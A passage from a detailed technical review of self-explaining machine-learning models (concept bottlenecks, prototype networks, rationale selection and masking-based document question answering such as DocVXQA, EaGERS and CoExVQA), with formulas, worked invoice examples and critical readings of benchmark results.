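The first term is the rate at which the output changes with the input. The second uses $J_x^h$, the rates at which the concepts change, to give the rate at which the output would change if the weights stayed constant. By the product rule, the two terms differ by $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)$, the part of the change that comes from shifting weights. Keeping this difference small makes the model behave like a linear one near each input. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\mathcal{L}_h$, where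 $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises wrong answers and $\mathcal{L}_h$ penalises concepts that lose too much information to reconstruct the input.

The penalty is meant to secure stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Stability is one of three properties that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to have. The other two are explicitness, meaning that people can understand the explanation immediately, and faithfulness, meaning that the weights reflect the true importance of the concepts. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the probability of a standard network's prediction changed by 0.0001 at most, but the post-hoc heatmaps changed considerably. SENN's explanations were much more stable.

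The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on this easy task. Without it, the network was effectively unrestricted and classified 99.11% of digits correctly. At the strongest setting, the network classified 98.7% correctly, making almost 50% more errors. On a harder set of small colour photographs, SENN classified 78.56% correctly, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par with models of its size.

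SENN's weakness is that it learns concepts without names, so people have to guess what each one stands for from the training images that activate it most. One concept in the digit model seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. Such guesses can be enough to find a fault. The photo model once mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

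### A layer of named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid the guessing because people choose the concepts in advance. Training examples carry labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. One part of the network predicts the concepts $c$ from the input, and a second part, often linear, predicts the answer $y$ from the concepts alone:

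$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y.$$

Suppose a model flags overdue invoices using two concepts, "due date has passed" and "stamped as paid", and the score $3c_1 - 4c_2 - 1$. On a badly scanned page, it gives the first concept 0.9 and the second 0.1. The score is 2.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.3, so the model flags the invoice. If a clerk sees a faint "PAID" stamp and changes the second value to 1, the score falls to −2.3 and the model no longer flags the invoice. The clerk can make this correction without retraining the model, which isn't possible with a heatmap.

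This control tends to reduce accuracy. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), bottleneck models often perform worse than unrestricted ones. Gao and colleagues explain that the bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts omits. The two-concept model would fail on an invoice whose deadline the supplier had extended by hand, however well it read the page.

Hybrid models add a side channel that carries information outside the named concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction. Even without a side channel, a concept value can carry more information than its name suggests. If the model outputs 0.91 for "stamped as paid" on pages from one supplier and 0.93 on pages from another, the part that predicts from the concepts can learn to use that difference. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how such bypasses produce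 accurate models with unfaithful explanations. It proposes having a frozen model caption the image, independently of the classifier that uses the captions.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), released in February, takes the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with it. Just before the model chooses a token, its internal state $h$ goes through a layer that splits it into three parts:

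$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts and $\hat{u}$ a weighted sum for concepts that the model learned without names, of which there are three times as many. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two miss. The last step is linear, so the score of any candidate token $y$ splits the same way, with $W_y$ the vector for that token:

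$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot\hat{k} \;+\; W_y\cdot\hat{u} \;+\; W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

This split is exact, unlike a post-hoc estimate. If a token's score of 10 consists of 6 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual, those are the amounts that entered the sum. But the three parts always add up to the original state, so as long as the residual stays in, the layer divides up the prediction without restricting it. Madsen and colleagues tried dropping the residual and found that the model lost too much capability. They discourage the model from relying on it by randomly switching it off in training, and named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total score magnitude. That figure doesn't measure how much a person could read, because it includes the unnamed concepts.

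Users can steer the text towards a topic by adding that concept's vector to the model's internal state. On a scale from 0 to 2, an automated judge gave steering 1.25 for how strongly the concept came through and 1.06 for fluency. Asking for the topic in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59 on an earlier version of the model, so steering still reduces fluency.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, two ordinary models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues say it is within about 10% of its peers, which is roughly right for the average of the six models they list, though two of those are much weaker than the rest. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B scoring 33.6, LLaMA3 55.4 and OLMo 2 51.7. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the other models had 2 to 16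 times as much computation and different training data.

In a better-controlled experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models on the same data with and without the layer, and found no sign that the performance loss it causes grows with scale. As they acknowledge, the comparison somewhat favors the larger models, because the fixed library takes up 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in one with 8 billion. It is still the best available evidence that the performance loss from a concept layer need not increase as language models grow.

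### A comparison with stored examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction by pointing to something similar in the training data. The best-known version for images is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2019. It turns an image into a grid of patch embeddings $z_j$ and compares each with a set of learned prototypes $p_m$, every one of which corresponds to a patch of a real training image. The highest similarity anywhere in the image becomes that prototype's score, and the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum:

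$$s_m = \max_j\, \text{sim}(z_j, p_m), \qquad f_c(x) = \sum_m w_{cm}\,s_m.$$

For a model that identifies the supplier of an invoice, the prototypes might be supplier A's logo, supplier A's footer and supplier B's logo. On a new page they score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of 2 for logos and 1 for the footer, A gets 2.1 and B gets 0.8. The user sees the matching part of the page beside the stored logo and can judge whether they look alike. If one of A's prototypes is a coffee stain that appeared on several of its invoices, a developer can delete it.

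Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Depending on the underlying network, it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and in a few cases slightly more accurate. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM (2026), which applies the idea to language models. It builds each prediction from a few prototypes, each tied to a group of related training examples.

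A prototype match shows that two patches are close by the network's measure of similarity, which may not be the resemblance a person notices. Two logos might match because of their colour, their shape or the grain left by the scanner.

### A selected piece of the input

In a select-then-predict model, the explanation is a part of the input itself. The design comes from text classification, where Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed it in 2016. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, give the standard formulation. For a text $X$ of $n$ words, the locator $g$ outputs a mask $M$ with $m_i = 1$ for each word it keeps and 0 for the rest. The reader $p$ receives only the kept words, $M \odot X$, and predicts the label $Y$. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

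$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\bigl(p(M \odot X),\,Y\bigr) + \lambda_1\Bigl|\alpha - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i} m_i\Bigr| + \lambda_2\sum_{i}\bigl|m_i - m_{i-1}\bigr|\Bigr].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second holds the share of kept words near a target $\alpha$, because otherwise the locator could keep every word. The third penalises switches between kept and hidden words, which favours connected phrases.

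Suppose the question is whether an invoice is for more than $500, and the text is "Invoice 1042 Subtotal $900 Tax $90 Total due $990 Thanks". With $\alpha = 0.3$, the locator should keep three of the ten words. Keeping "Total due $990" adds a penalty of $2\lambda_2$, because the mask switches on once and off once. Keeping "Subtotal", "$90" and "$990" adds a penalty of $6\lambda_2$ and is harder to read. If the locator picks the wrong phrase, a user can select another and run the reader again.

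Hiding words lowers accuracy when the evidence is spread out. In a 2020 comparison by Sarthak Jain and colleagues, a full-text model scored about 0.9 on judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, while a version that kept a fifth of the words scored about 0.8. Jain and colleagues trained that version's locator and reader separately because joint training is difficult.

This is difficult partly because the training objective doesn't specify which evidence is correct. The locator learns only from whether the reader succeeds, and the reader can succeed using the wrong evidence. Beer reviews that praise the smell usually praise the taste as well, so a locator meant to find evidence about smell can pick a phrase about taste and rarely be penalized.

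Stronger language models made this worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues measured how well the selected words matched those people had marked as evidence about smell. A small recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, scored 41.8 out of 100 (F1). BERT, a much larger transformer, scored only 32.0. By their loosest criterion, for almost 70% of the test texts, BERT made a correct prediction but selected words that largely missed the marked evidence and included many punctuation marks or words like "the".

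They blame the mixing of information between tokens, which after many layers makes the embeddings so similar that the locator can hardly tell them apart. They instead use the transformer's early layers as the locator and its later layers as the reader. This improved agreement by up to 17% over earlier methods with such models. Document readers are also transformers, so a locator that works on heavily mixed patch embeddings could have the same problem.

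The reader is usually a large neural network, and nothing in this design explains what it does with the words it gets. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola criticized Lei's model in 2018 for showing which part of the input it uses but not how it uses it. By contrast, the last step in SENN and linear concept bottlenecks is a sum that anyone can check, but an uninterpretable network produces the concepts that go into that sum.

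### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for built-in explanations in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. In her view, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model on every input could replace it. A person denied bail on the basis of a model therefore gets a post-hoc explanation that describes a different calculation from the one used in their case.

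Rudin argues that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful columns such as age or number of previous arrests. For such data, she calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, a myth. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and prior offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

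She also has a more general reason to expect such rules to exist. For many datasets, there is a large set of different models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand. Developers therefore have a reason to look for an interpretable model, but no guarantee of finding one. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

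One reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mainly from structured data. The value of one pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules over pixels can read a scanned invoice. Gao and colleagues write that transparent models historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, though they think recent designs have narrowed the gap. Rudin's claim was weaker for images from the start, and ProtoPNet, her own approach to images, keeps a large neural network underneath the prototypes. Her argument therefore supports trying self-explaining designs for documents, but how much accuracy they lose remains a matter for experiment.

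Some recent evidence counts against a general conflict between a model's ability and its clarity. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted internal features from six vision models and asked people to click where each feature would respond in a new image. Scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance, and did not correlate with the models' performance on any benchmark. This is at most indirect support for Rudin, because there were only six models and the features were extracted after training.

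### Built-in explanations that mislead

The other reply to Rudin is that a self-explaining model's explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested this in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) on graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and connections, such as molecules. The self-explaining versions output a small part of the graph as the reason for their answer. Christiansen and colleagues tested four such models on two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets. They ran each model on the explanation alone and on the graph without it, recorded how often this changed whether the answer was right, and repeated the test with random parts of the graph of equal size.

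Most of the models were over 80% accurate, but many of their explanations were no better than random ones. In the most striking case, a prototype model correctly identified which of two shapes each graph contained. Removing its explanations affected 1% of its answers, while removing random parts affected 50%. Keeping only the explanations affected 59%, compared with 50% for keeping only random parts. The model therefore relied mostly on parts of the graph outside its explanations. The same model did well on one of the molecule datasets, where keeping only the explanation affected 7% of answers, compared with 20% for random parts. Checking its explanations on that dataset would not have revealed that they were unreliable on the shapes.

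Christiansen and colleagues suggest this happens because a prototype model's explanation, though faithful to its prototypes by construction, must be translated back into nodes and connections to be shown to a person, and that translation is inexact. It also matters that the predictor in these models could see the whole graph, and the explanation was cut out afterwards from a softer weighting or comparison. The results are preliminary, and the smallest dataset had only 188 molecules. A fragment of a graph is also as unusual an input as a blanked page, though the comparison with random fragments largely accounts for that.

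An explanation can score low on faithfulness without being deceptive. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest explanation that determines the answer has a faithfulness of zero. Its measure is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is zero whenever either one is zero. If an invoice prints the total twice, a box around one copy would score zero because the other copy makes it unnecessary, even though a clerk would accept it.

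Hiding the rest of the input doesn't rule out misleading explanations either. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, prove that several self-explaining graph networks can be perfectly accurate while their explanations have nothing to do with how they infer the label, because the choice of what to show the predictor can itself encode the label. They deliberately trained models to do this and found that many existing measures of faithfulness often failed to detect it. Rudin's objection to post-hoc methods, that the explanation may not match the model's calculation, therefore also applies to some built-in explanations.

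### Why regions suit documents

Concepts and prototypes work poorly for questions about documents. A concept layer could list "contains a total" but not every amount that an invoice might show, and a prototype network can match a new page only with what was in its training data. Regions of the page avoid this limit because a region can contain a figure that has never appeared on any other page.

Selection also works better on a document page than in a beer review. Opinions about smell may be scattered over several sentences, and even careful readers can disagree about which words express them, while the total of an invoice is usually printed in one or two places. This design doesn't explain how the model gets from the selected region to the answer, but most DocVQA answers are copied word for word from the page, so that step often amounts to reading a few characters, which a person can repeat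 by eye.

Above all, the person can check a document model's evidence against the page. If the model shows a box around "$180,000", anyone who can read can find that spot and see whether the label next to it is "Total" or "Deposit". To judge a SENN concept, they would have to study its training examples, and to judge a fragment of a molecule, they would need to know chemistry.

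## How can a model learn to hide most of a page and answer from the rest?

A locator has to learn which region of the page to keep, but neither DocVQA nor PFL-DocVQA came with boxes around the answers. DocVXQA, built by Souibgui and colleagues, instead learns from whether its answers are right, with some guidance from a second model. It gives each patch of the page a value for how much of it to keep, then answers from what remains.

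### Two passes through one network

DocVXQA builds on Pix2Struct, a model that reads documents without OCR. Pix2Struct was originally trained to turn screenshots of web pages into simplified HTML. When it answers a question about a page, its input is an image of the page with the question printed on it.

Suppose the page is an invoice and the question is "What is the total amount?" In the first pass, the whole page goes through the encoder and the decoder. A small added network, the mask head, then uses the patch embeddings, the decoder's attention and each patch's position to assign every patch a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form the mask $M$. The system multiplies the page $X$ by the mask, which leaves patches with the value 1 unchanged and removes those with the value 0. The masked page, $X \odot M$, goes through the same network with the question, and this second pass produces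 the final answer.

The mask head therefore locates the part of the page to keep visible, and the second pass answers from that part. Training adjusts the encoder, the mask head and the layer that outputs the text, but leaves the decoder frozen so that the model keeps writing text the same way.

In this design, the mask head draws on a pass over the whole page, including what the decoder attended to, so the network may already have computed an answer before it selects what to keep. The mask is also soft during training. A value of 0.2 dims a patch without removing it, and a network may be able to read print that is too faint for a person. The mask becomes a hard restriction only when the team tests the model, using a cut-off that turns every value into "keep" or "hide".

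### From the information bottleneck to a training objective

Souibgui and colleagues derive their training objective from the information bottleneck, a general recipe for compressing data while keeping what is needed for a particular prediction. It uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. With $Y$ for the correct answer and $T = X \odot M$ for the masked page, the objective is

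$$\min\; \beta\, I(X;T) - I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalises information the masked page keeps about the original page, the second rewards information it keeps about the answer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

The second term is easy to handle. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the answer, $H(Y)$, minus the uncertainty that remains once the masked page is known:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid T).$$

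$H(Y)$ depends only on the dataset, so the model can increase $I(T;Y)$ only by reducing $H(Y \mid T)$. Nobody can compute that quantity exactly, but the reader's own probabilities $p_\theta$ give an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(Y\mid T)\bigr] \;\ge\; H(Y\mid T).$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training models that write text. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Ordinary training on the masked page therefore pushes the mask to keep the parts of the page that help the reader predict the correct answer.

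The first term is much harder. For a given question, the page determines the masked page, so $I(X;T)$ reduces to $H(T)$, the uncertainty about what a masked page will look like. Estimating it requires knowing how masked pages vary across the whole dataset, and each page has a huge number of pixels. Souibgui and colleagues tried a method that estimates mutual information from the similarities between examples in a training batch. Despite extensive experiments, it did not give the results they expected, and they suspect it was too sensitive to its settings on such large inputs. Small batches may have contributed, since the final model trained on five pages at a time.

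They replaced the term with a simpler penalty on the mask itself. Leaving aside the weighting of its parts, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}} = \sum_{i,j} |m_{ij}| \;+\; \sum_{i,j}\bigl(|m_{i+1,j}-m_{ij}| + |m_{i,j+1}-m_{ij}|\bigr),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the value for the patch in row $i$ and column $j$. The first sum grows with the amount of page kept. The second grows with every jump between neighbouring patches. It is the two-dimensional version of the penalty that favours connected phrases in text models. With equal weights, keeping four patches in a square block costs 4 + 8 = 12, and keeping four isolated patches costs 4 + 16 = 20.

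This penalty measures area, which is only a rough substitute for information. A patch of blank margin adds as much to the penalty as a patch with the total printed on it, though the blank one reveals almost nothing. The theory therefore motivates the design but doesn't give the trained model an information-theoretic guarantee.

### A retrieval model shows where to look

Models trained with these two terms tended to keep the answer and little else. For a question about equipment maintenance expenses, the mask would show "6,000" without the words that identify it. Souibgui and colleagues object that such a mask merely repeats the answer as an image. To make the mask include the context, they used a model built for searching documents.

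Faysse, Sibille and colleagues (2024), in *ColPali*, trained a vision-language model to find the page that answers a question. ColPali turns every piece of the question and every patch of the page into a list of 128 numbers. To score a page, it finds the best-matching patch for each piece of the question and adds up the matches:

$$\text{LI}(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \bigl\langle E_q^{(i)}, E_d^{(j)} \bigr\rangle .$$

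Here $E_q^{(i)}$ represents piece $i$ of the question $q$, $E_d^{(j)}$ patch $j$ of the page $d$, and the brackets stand for their dot product. Laying the individual matches over the page gives a heatmap. In one example, the question is which hour of the day had the highest electricity generation. The word "hour" matches "hourly" and "hours" on the page, as well as the chart axis that shows the hours.

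ColPali learned only to rank the right page above wrong ones, without labels for where on the page the answer was. Its heatmaps still contain useful information about location. In *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, Georgiou (2025) used a newer model of the same type to score the text blocks that OCR had found on a page. A selected block counted as a hit if its overlap with the true evidence was at least half of their combined area. The hit rate was 59.7%, compared with about 6.7% for random selection.

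The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The random figure is an estimate for picking one block out of 15, but the method seems to have returned many blocks per page, since it returned only 28.8% less text than the whole page contains. The patches are also coarse. Georgiou calculates that, for a 50-by-20-pixel label, more than half the area of the patches covering it can belong to something else.

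Souibgui and colleagues found that ColPali's heatmaps often failed to match human intuition, so they used them as a starting point for the mask. They call the heatmap a prior, $M_p$, and penalise the squared difference between it and the learned mask. The full objective is

$$\min\; \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(M_p, M) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$. ColPali appears only in the training objective, so the finished model can answer without it.

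### The effect of each term

Souibgui and colleagues trained the model with one, two and all three terms and tested each version on DocVQA:

| Terms in the objective | Exact match | ANLS | Share of page kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy and sparsity | 19% | 0.36 | 2% |
| Cross-entropy, sparsity and retrieval prior | 38% | 0.54 | 23% |

Cross-entropy alone doesn't limit how much of the page the model shows, so it shows the whole page. Adding the sparsity penalty shrinks the visible area to 2% of the page, and the model loses almost half of its ANLS. Souibgui and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, because the model learned to ignore context that would have helped on new pages. With so little visible, missing the answer by a line also hides it completely. Even when the visible area is in the right place, the reader may do poorly on nearly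 empty pages. When Indrehus and colleagues masked everything except the true location of the answer, their reader's ANLS was only 0.54.

The version with the retrieval prior recovers more than half of the lost ANLS, but it also keeps more than eleven times as much of the page as the tiny masks did. The improvement could come from the larger masks, from ColPali's guidance about where to look, or both. A weaker sparsity penalty might have produced masks of the same size without ColPali, but Souibgui and colleagues report no such run.

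One DocVXQA example also shows that the second pass does not always reproduce the first pass's answer. For a question about the delivery point on a form, the correct answer is "phipps bend", but the full DocVXQA model answered "miops Reid" from the whole page and "shipping pound" from the masked one. When the two answers differ, the part of the page left visible is evidence for the second answer and does not explain the first.

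### Cut-offs and boxes

The mask head's raw output is a patchwork of values, so the system cleans it up before displaying it. It discards patches with almost no variation in brightness, because these are usually blank paper. It then draws a box around each connected group of remaining patches and keeps the three boxes with the highest confidence.

The cut-off between "keep" and "hide" matters more than the number of boxes. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the visible area on DocVQA from 23% to 11% of the page and lowers ANLS from 0.54 to 0.46. Allowing up to 100 boxes raises the visible area to 40% and ANLS to 0.60. Keeping only the best box still shows 21% of the page, with an ANLS of 0.52, so that box usually covers a large block, and a person checking an amount may still have to search through it.

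At cut-offs of 0.7 and above, the clean-up reduces the visible area by dropping stray patches, and raises accuracy by drawing a full box around each ragged group, which restores missing pieces of words. But the region on the screen is then partly the product of hand-written rules that were not part of the model's training.

Indrehus and colleagues criticise the design for relying on this extensive post-processing. They also call the mask ambiguous, because a visible patch may contain the answer or only relate to the question. On the invoice, the user would see the same kind of box whether it marked the total because the model read the answer there, or the table header because ColPali matched it with the word "amount".

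### How the masks compare with post-hoc heatmaps

Souibgui and colleagues compared their masks with raw attention from Pix2Struct's last layer, rollout, Grad-CAM and ColPali's heatmap used directly. For Grad-CAM, they computed a map for each piece of the answer and merged the maps. They cleaned up each map in the same way, and a reader then answered from the visible part. The table gives exact match, ANLS and the share of the page kept, with each method's cut-off in brackets.

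| Method | DocVQA: exact | ANLS | Page kept | PFL-DocVQA: exact | ANLS | Page kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, nothing hidden | 56% | 0.68 | 100% | 80% | 0.92 | 100% |
| DocVXQA, nothing hidden | 51% | 0.65 | 100% | 57% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Raw attention (0.05) | 34% | 0.46 | 38% | 6% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Raw attention (0.10) | 20% | 0.32 | 20% | 4% | 0.10 | 17% |
| Rollout (0.00001) | 6% | 0.11 | 7% | 0% | 0.03 | 5% |
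| Grad-CAM (0.50) | 1% | 0.05 | 18% | 0% | 0.03 | 16% |
| ColPali heatmap (0.50) | 38% | 0.50 | 23% | 28% | 0.39 | 18% |
| DocVXQA (0.70) | 38% | 0.54 | 23% | 43% | 0.66 | 22% |
| DocVXQA (0.80) | 30% | 0.46 | 11% | 33% | 0.54 | 13% |

The scores are hard to compare without knowing how much of the page each method keeps. Raw attention reaches an ANLS of 0.46 on DocVQA with 38% of the page visible, and DocVXQA reaches the same score with 11%. Rollout scores only 0.11, but even its lowest cut-off keeps just 7% of the page. That small share can't fully explain the low score, because DocVXQA without the retrieval prior scores 0.36 with 2%.

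Of the alternatives, ColPali's heatmap comes closest to DocVXQA. On DocVQA, it shows the same share of the page and gets as many answers exactly right, so training a model to mask pages gained only 0.04 in ANLS. On the invoices, DocVXQA does much better, and even its stricter setting beats ColPali while showing less of the page.

Some of the difference between the datasets may come from ColPali's training. Faysse and colleagues trained it on 118,695 pairs of questions and pages, including 39,463 from DocVQA's training set and none from PFL-DocVQA. They also trained a version on an entirely separate collection, and it scored only 2.2 points out of 100 lower on average in page retrieval, so familiarity with the dataset probably isn't the whole explanation. However, Souibgui and colleagues gave ColPali the answer along with the question for this comparison, which should have made the right spot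 easier to find.

The choice of reader favours DocVXQA. The team tested all the masks with its own fine-tuned Pix2Struct, apparently the one trained on DocVXQA's masks. A reader trained on pages with a few visible blocks may do poorly on the small fragments that attention leaves visible, even when they contain the answer. Running the original Pix2Struct on every mask as well would have shown how much this matters. Training on masks also changed the reader more than Souibgui and colleagues suggest. They describe a "slight decrease" on unmasked pages, which fits DocVQA, but on unmasked invoices exact matches fell from 80% to 57%.

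More importantly, the comparison measures whether a reader can find the *correct* answer in the visible region, not whether the heatmap is faithful to the model. Suppose Pix2Struct wrongly takes its answer from the subtotal, and a heatmap faithfully highlights the subtotal. The reader sees only the subtotal and gives the wrong answer, so the heatmap scores zero. A heatmap that highlights the true total would score full marks, although the model never used it. The scores are good evidence that DocVXQA selects more useful regions than attention or Grad-CAM, and participants in its human studies preferred its masks too. But the scores don't show that the other maps misrepresent the model they were meant to explain.

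DocVXQA also lost its lead on invoices to the later model by Indrehus and colleagues, which looks for the answer's location first. That model reached an ANLS of 0.78 on PFL-DocVQA, but only 0.43 on DocVQA.

### EaGERS hides the page without any training

A general-purpose model can also answer from a masked page without learning to make masks. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) tests such a method, EaGERS, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters.

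EaGERS first gives the model the page and the question and asks it to describe where to find the answer, without giving the answer. For the invoice, this rationale might mention the last line of the table at the bottom right. The system then cuts the page into a grid of 25 or 50 cells. Three models that place text and images in a common space, CLIP, BLIP and ALIGN, each measure how similar every cell is to the rationale. Each picks its top 30% of cells (8 of 25 or 15 of 50). The system keeps the cells chosen by majority vote and blacks out the rest. In a second query, Qwen answers the question from the masked page without seeing the rationale.

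| Setting | Exact match | ANLS (out of 100) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, one query | 71.2% | 82.9 | 7.2 |
| 25 cells, no margin | 64.2% | 75.3 | 17.0 |
| 50 cells, no margin | 66.7% | 77.9 | 17.5 |
| 25 cells, 15% margin | 72.7% | 82.5 | 16.7 |
| 50 cells, 15% margin | 74.5% | 83.3 | 17.5 |

On the DocVQA validation questions, the best version of EaGERS slightly outperforms the same model given the whole page. Hormazábal and colleagues suggest that restricting the view may help the model pick out the answer. However, exact match rises by 3.3 points and ANLS by only 0.4. If every new exact match had replaced a completely wrong answer, ANLS would have risen by about 3.3 points too, unless other answers got worse. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier wording, such as an amount without a stray symbol, and some may be offset by worse answers where the evidence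 was blacked out.

EaGERS needs the margin to outperform the unrestricted model. Without it, EaGERS gets fewer answers right at both grid sizes. The grid is fixed regardless of the text, so a cell boundary can cut through "$180,000", and the margin restores the missing half. The margin also reveals more of the page, but Hormazábal and colleagues don't report how much. If it extends every side of a cell by 15% of the cell's size, an isolated cell grows by 69%. The visible share could then rise from 30% to as much as half of the page, though less where selected cells are neighbours.

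With that much of the page showing, the method should be compared with showing the same number of random cells with the same margin, which the study doesn't do. Many pages repeat information or have large blank areas, so random cells might also preserve quite a few answers. There is also some reason to doubt the matching step. When Faysse and colleagues tested a relative of CLIP on finding the right DocVQA page for a question, it scored 11.9 out of 100, compared with 54.4 for ColPali. Matching a rationale to part of a page is a different task, but it also depends on understanding printed text in an image. Replacing the three models with ColPali would be a natural experiment.

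The rationale can also fail by pointing to an irrelevant part of the page. Hormazábal and colleagues observed this occasionally but left measuring its frequency to future work.

EaGERS takes about 2.4 times as long per question as a single query, but a company can apply it to a model it already uses, without labelled regions or a training run. The visible cells are evidence only for the answer from the second query. If the company keeps the model's original answer and shows the cells beside it, the cells are a post-hoc explanation.

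## How can a model find the answer's location first and then read only that region?

Indrehus and colleagues published CoExVQA in May 2026. They designed it to avoid the ambiguity of DocVXQA's masks by separating the answer's location from the rest of the relevant text. The model first makes a heatmap of everything on the page that relates to the question. It then predicts one box for the answer's location and reads only what is inside that box.

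### From page to box to answer

Like DocVXQA, CoExVQA builds on Pix2Struct. Take an invoice with "$180,000" at the bottom right and the question "What is the total amount?" The encoder receives the page $x$ and the question $q$, and produces one embedding for each patch, 512 in the standard setup. A small added network, the question projector $P_Q$, then gives every patch a relevance between 0 and 1:

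$$E = \operatorname{Enc}(x, q), \qquad \hat{H}_Q = \sigma\bigl(P_Q(E, q)\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range. The resulting heatmap $\hat{H}_Q$ should be high around the totals and low over the supplier's address.

Next, the model adjusts the embeddings according to the heatmap, using a technique called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation). Two more small networks convert each patch's relevance into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every number in its embedding. The answer projector $P_A$ takes the adjusted embeddings and predicts the centre, width and height of a single box:

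$$\tilde{E} = E \odot (1 + \gamma) + \beta, \qquad \hat{b}_A = P_A(\tilde{E}, q).$$

Suppose one number in an embedding is 2. It becomes 3.1 on a relevant patch with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, but shrinks to 0.8 on an irrelevant patch with $\gamma = -0.6$ and $\beta = 0$. This step is soft gating because even the least relevant patch can affect where the box goes.

The hard restriction comes after the box. An operator $\mathcal{M}$ goes back to the original image and either masks everything outside the box or crops the image to it. The same encoder processes the result, and the decoder writes the answer $\hat{y}$:

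$$x_{\hat{b}} = \mathcal{M}(x;\, \hat{b}_A), \qquad \hat{y} = \operatorname{Dec}\bigl(\operatorname{Enc}(x_{\hat{b}}, q),\, q\bigr).$$

The decoder gets only the choice of region from the first pass, as a box defined by four numbers. If the heatmap highlights a heading that says "Totals" but the box leaves it out, the decoder produced the answer without access to that heading. The box shows what the decoder had to work with, and the heatmap is a clue to how the model chose the box.

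### Measuring a box

For a predicted box $\hat{b}$ and a true answer box $b$, with $|\cdot|$ for area, Indrehus and colleagues use three measures:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{b} \cap b|}{|\hat{b} \cup b|}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{|\hat{b} \cap b|}{|b|}, \qquad \text{AR} = \frac{|\hat{b}|}{|b|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Coverage is the fraction of the true box that lies inside the predicted one. The area ratio (AR) compares the sizes of the two boxes.

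Suppose "$180,000" takes up 100 by 20 pixels and the model predicts a box of 300 by 60 around it. The overlap is 2,000 pixels and the union is 18,000, so coverage is 1, IoU is 0.11 and the area ratio is 9. The reader gets the whole amount and perhaps the word "Total" beside it.

Now suppose the box is the right size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The area ratio is 1, but coverage falls to 0.5 and the reader gets only ",000". IoU still rises to 0.33, so this useless box scores higher than the earlier useful one.

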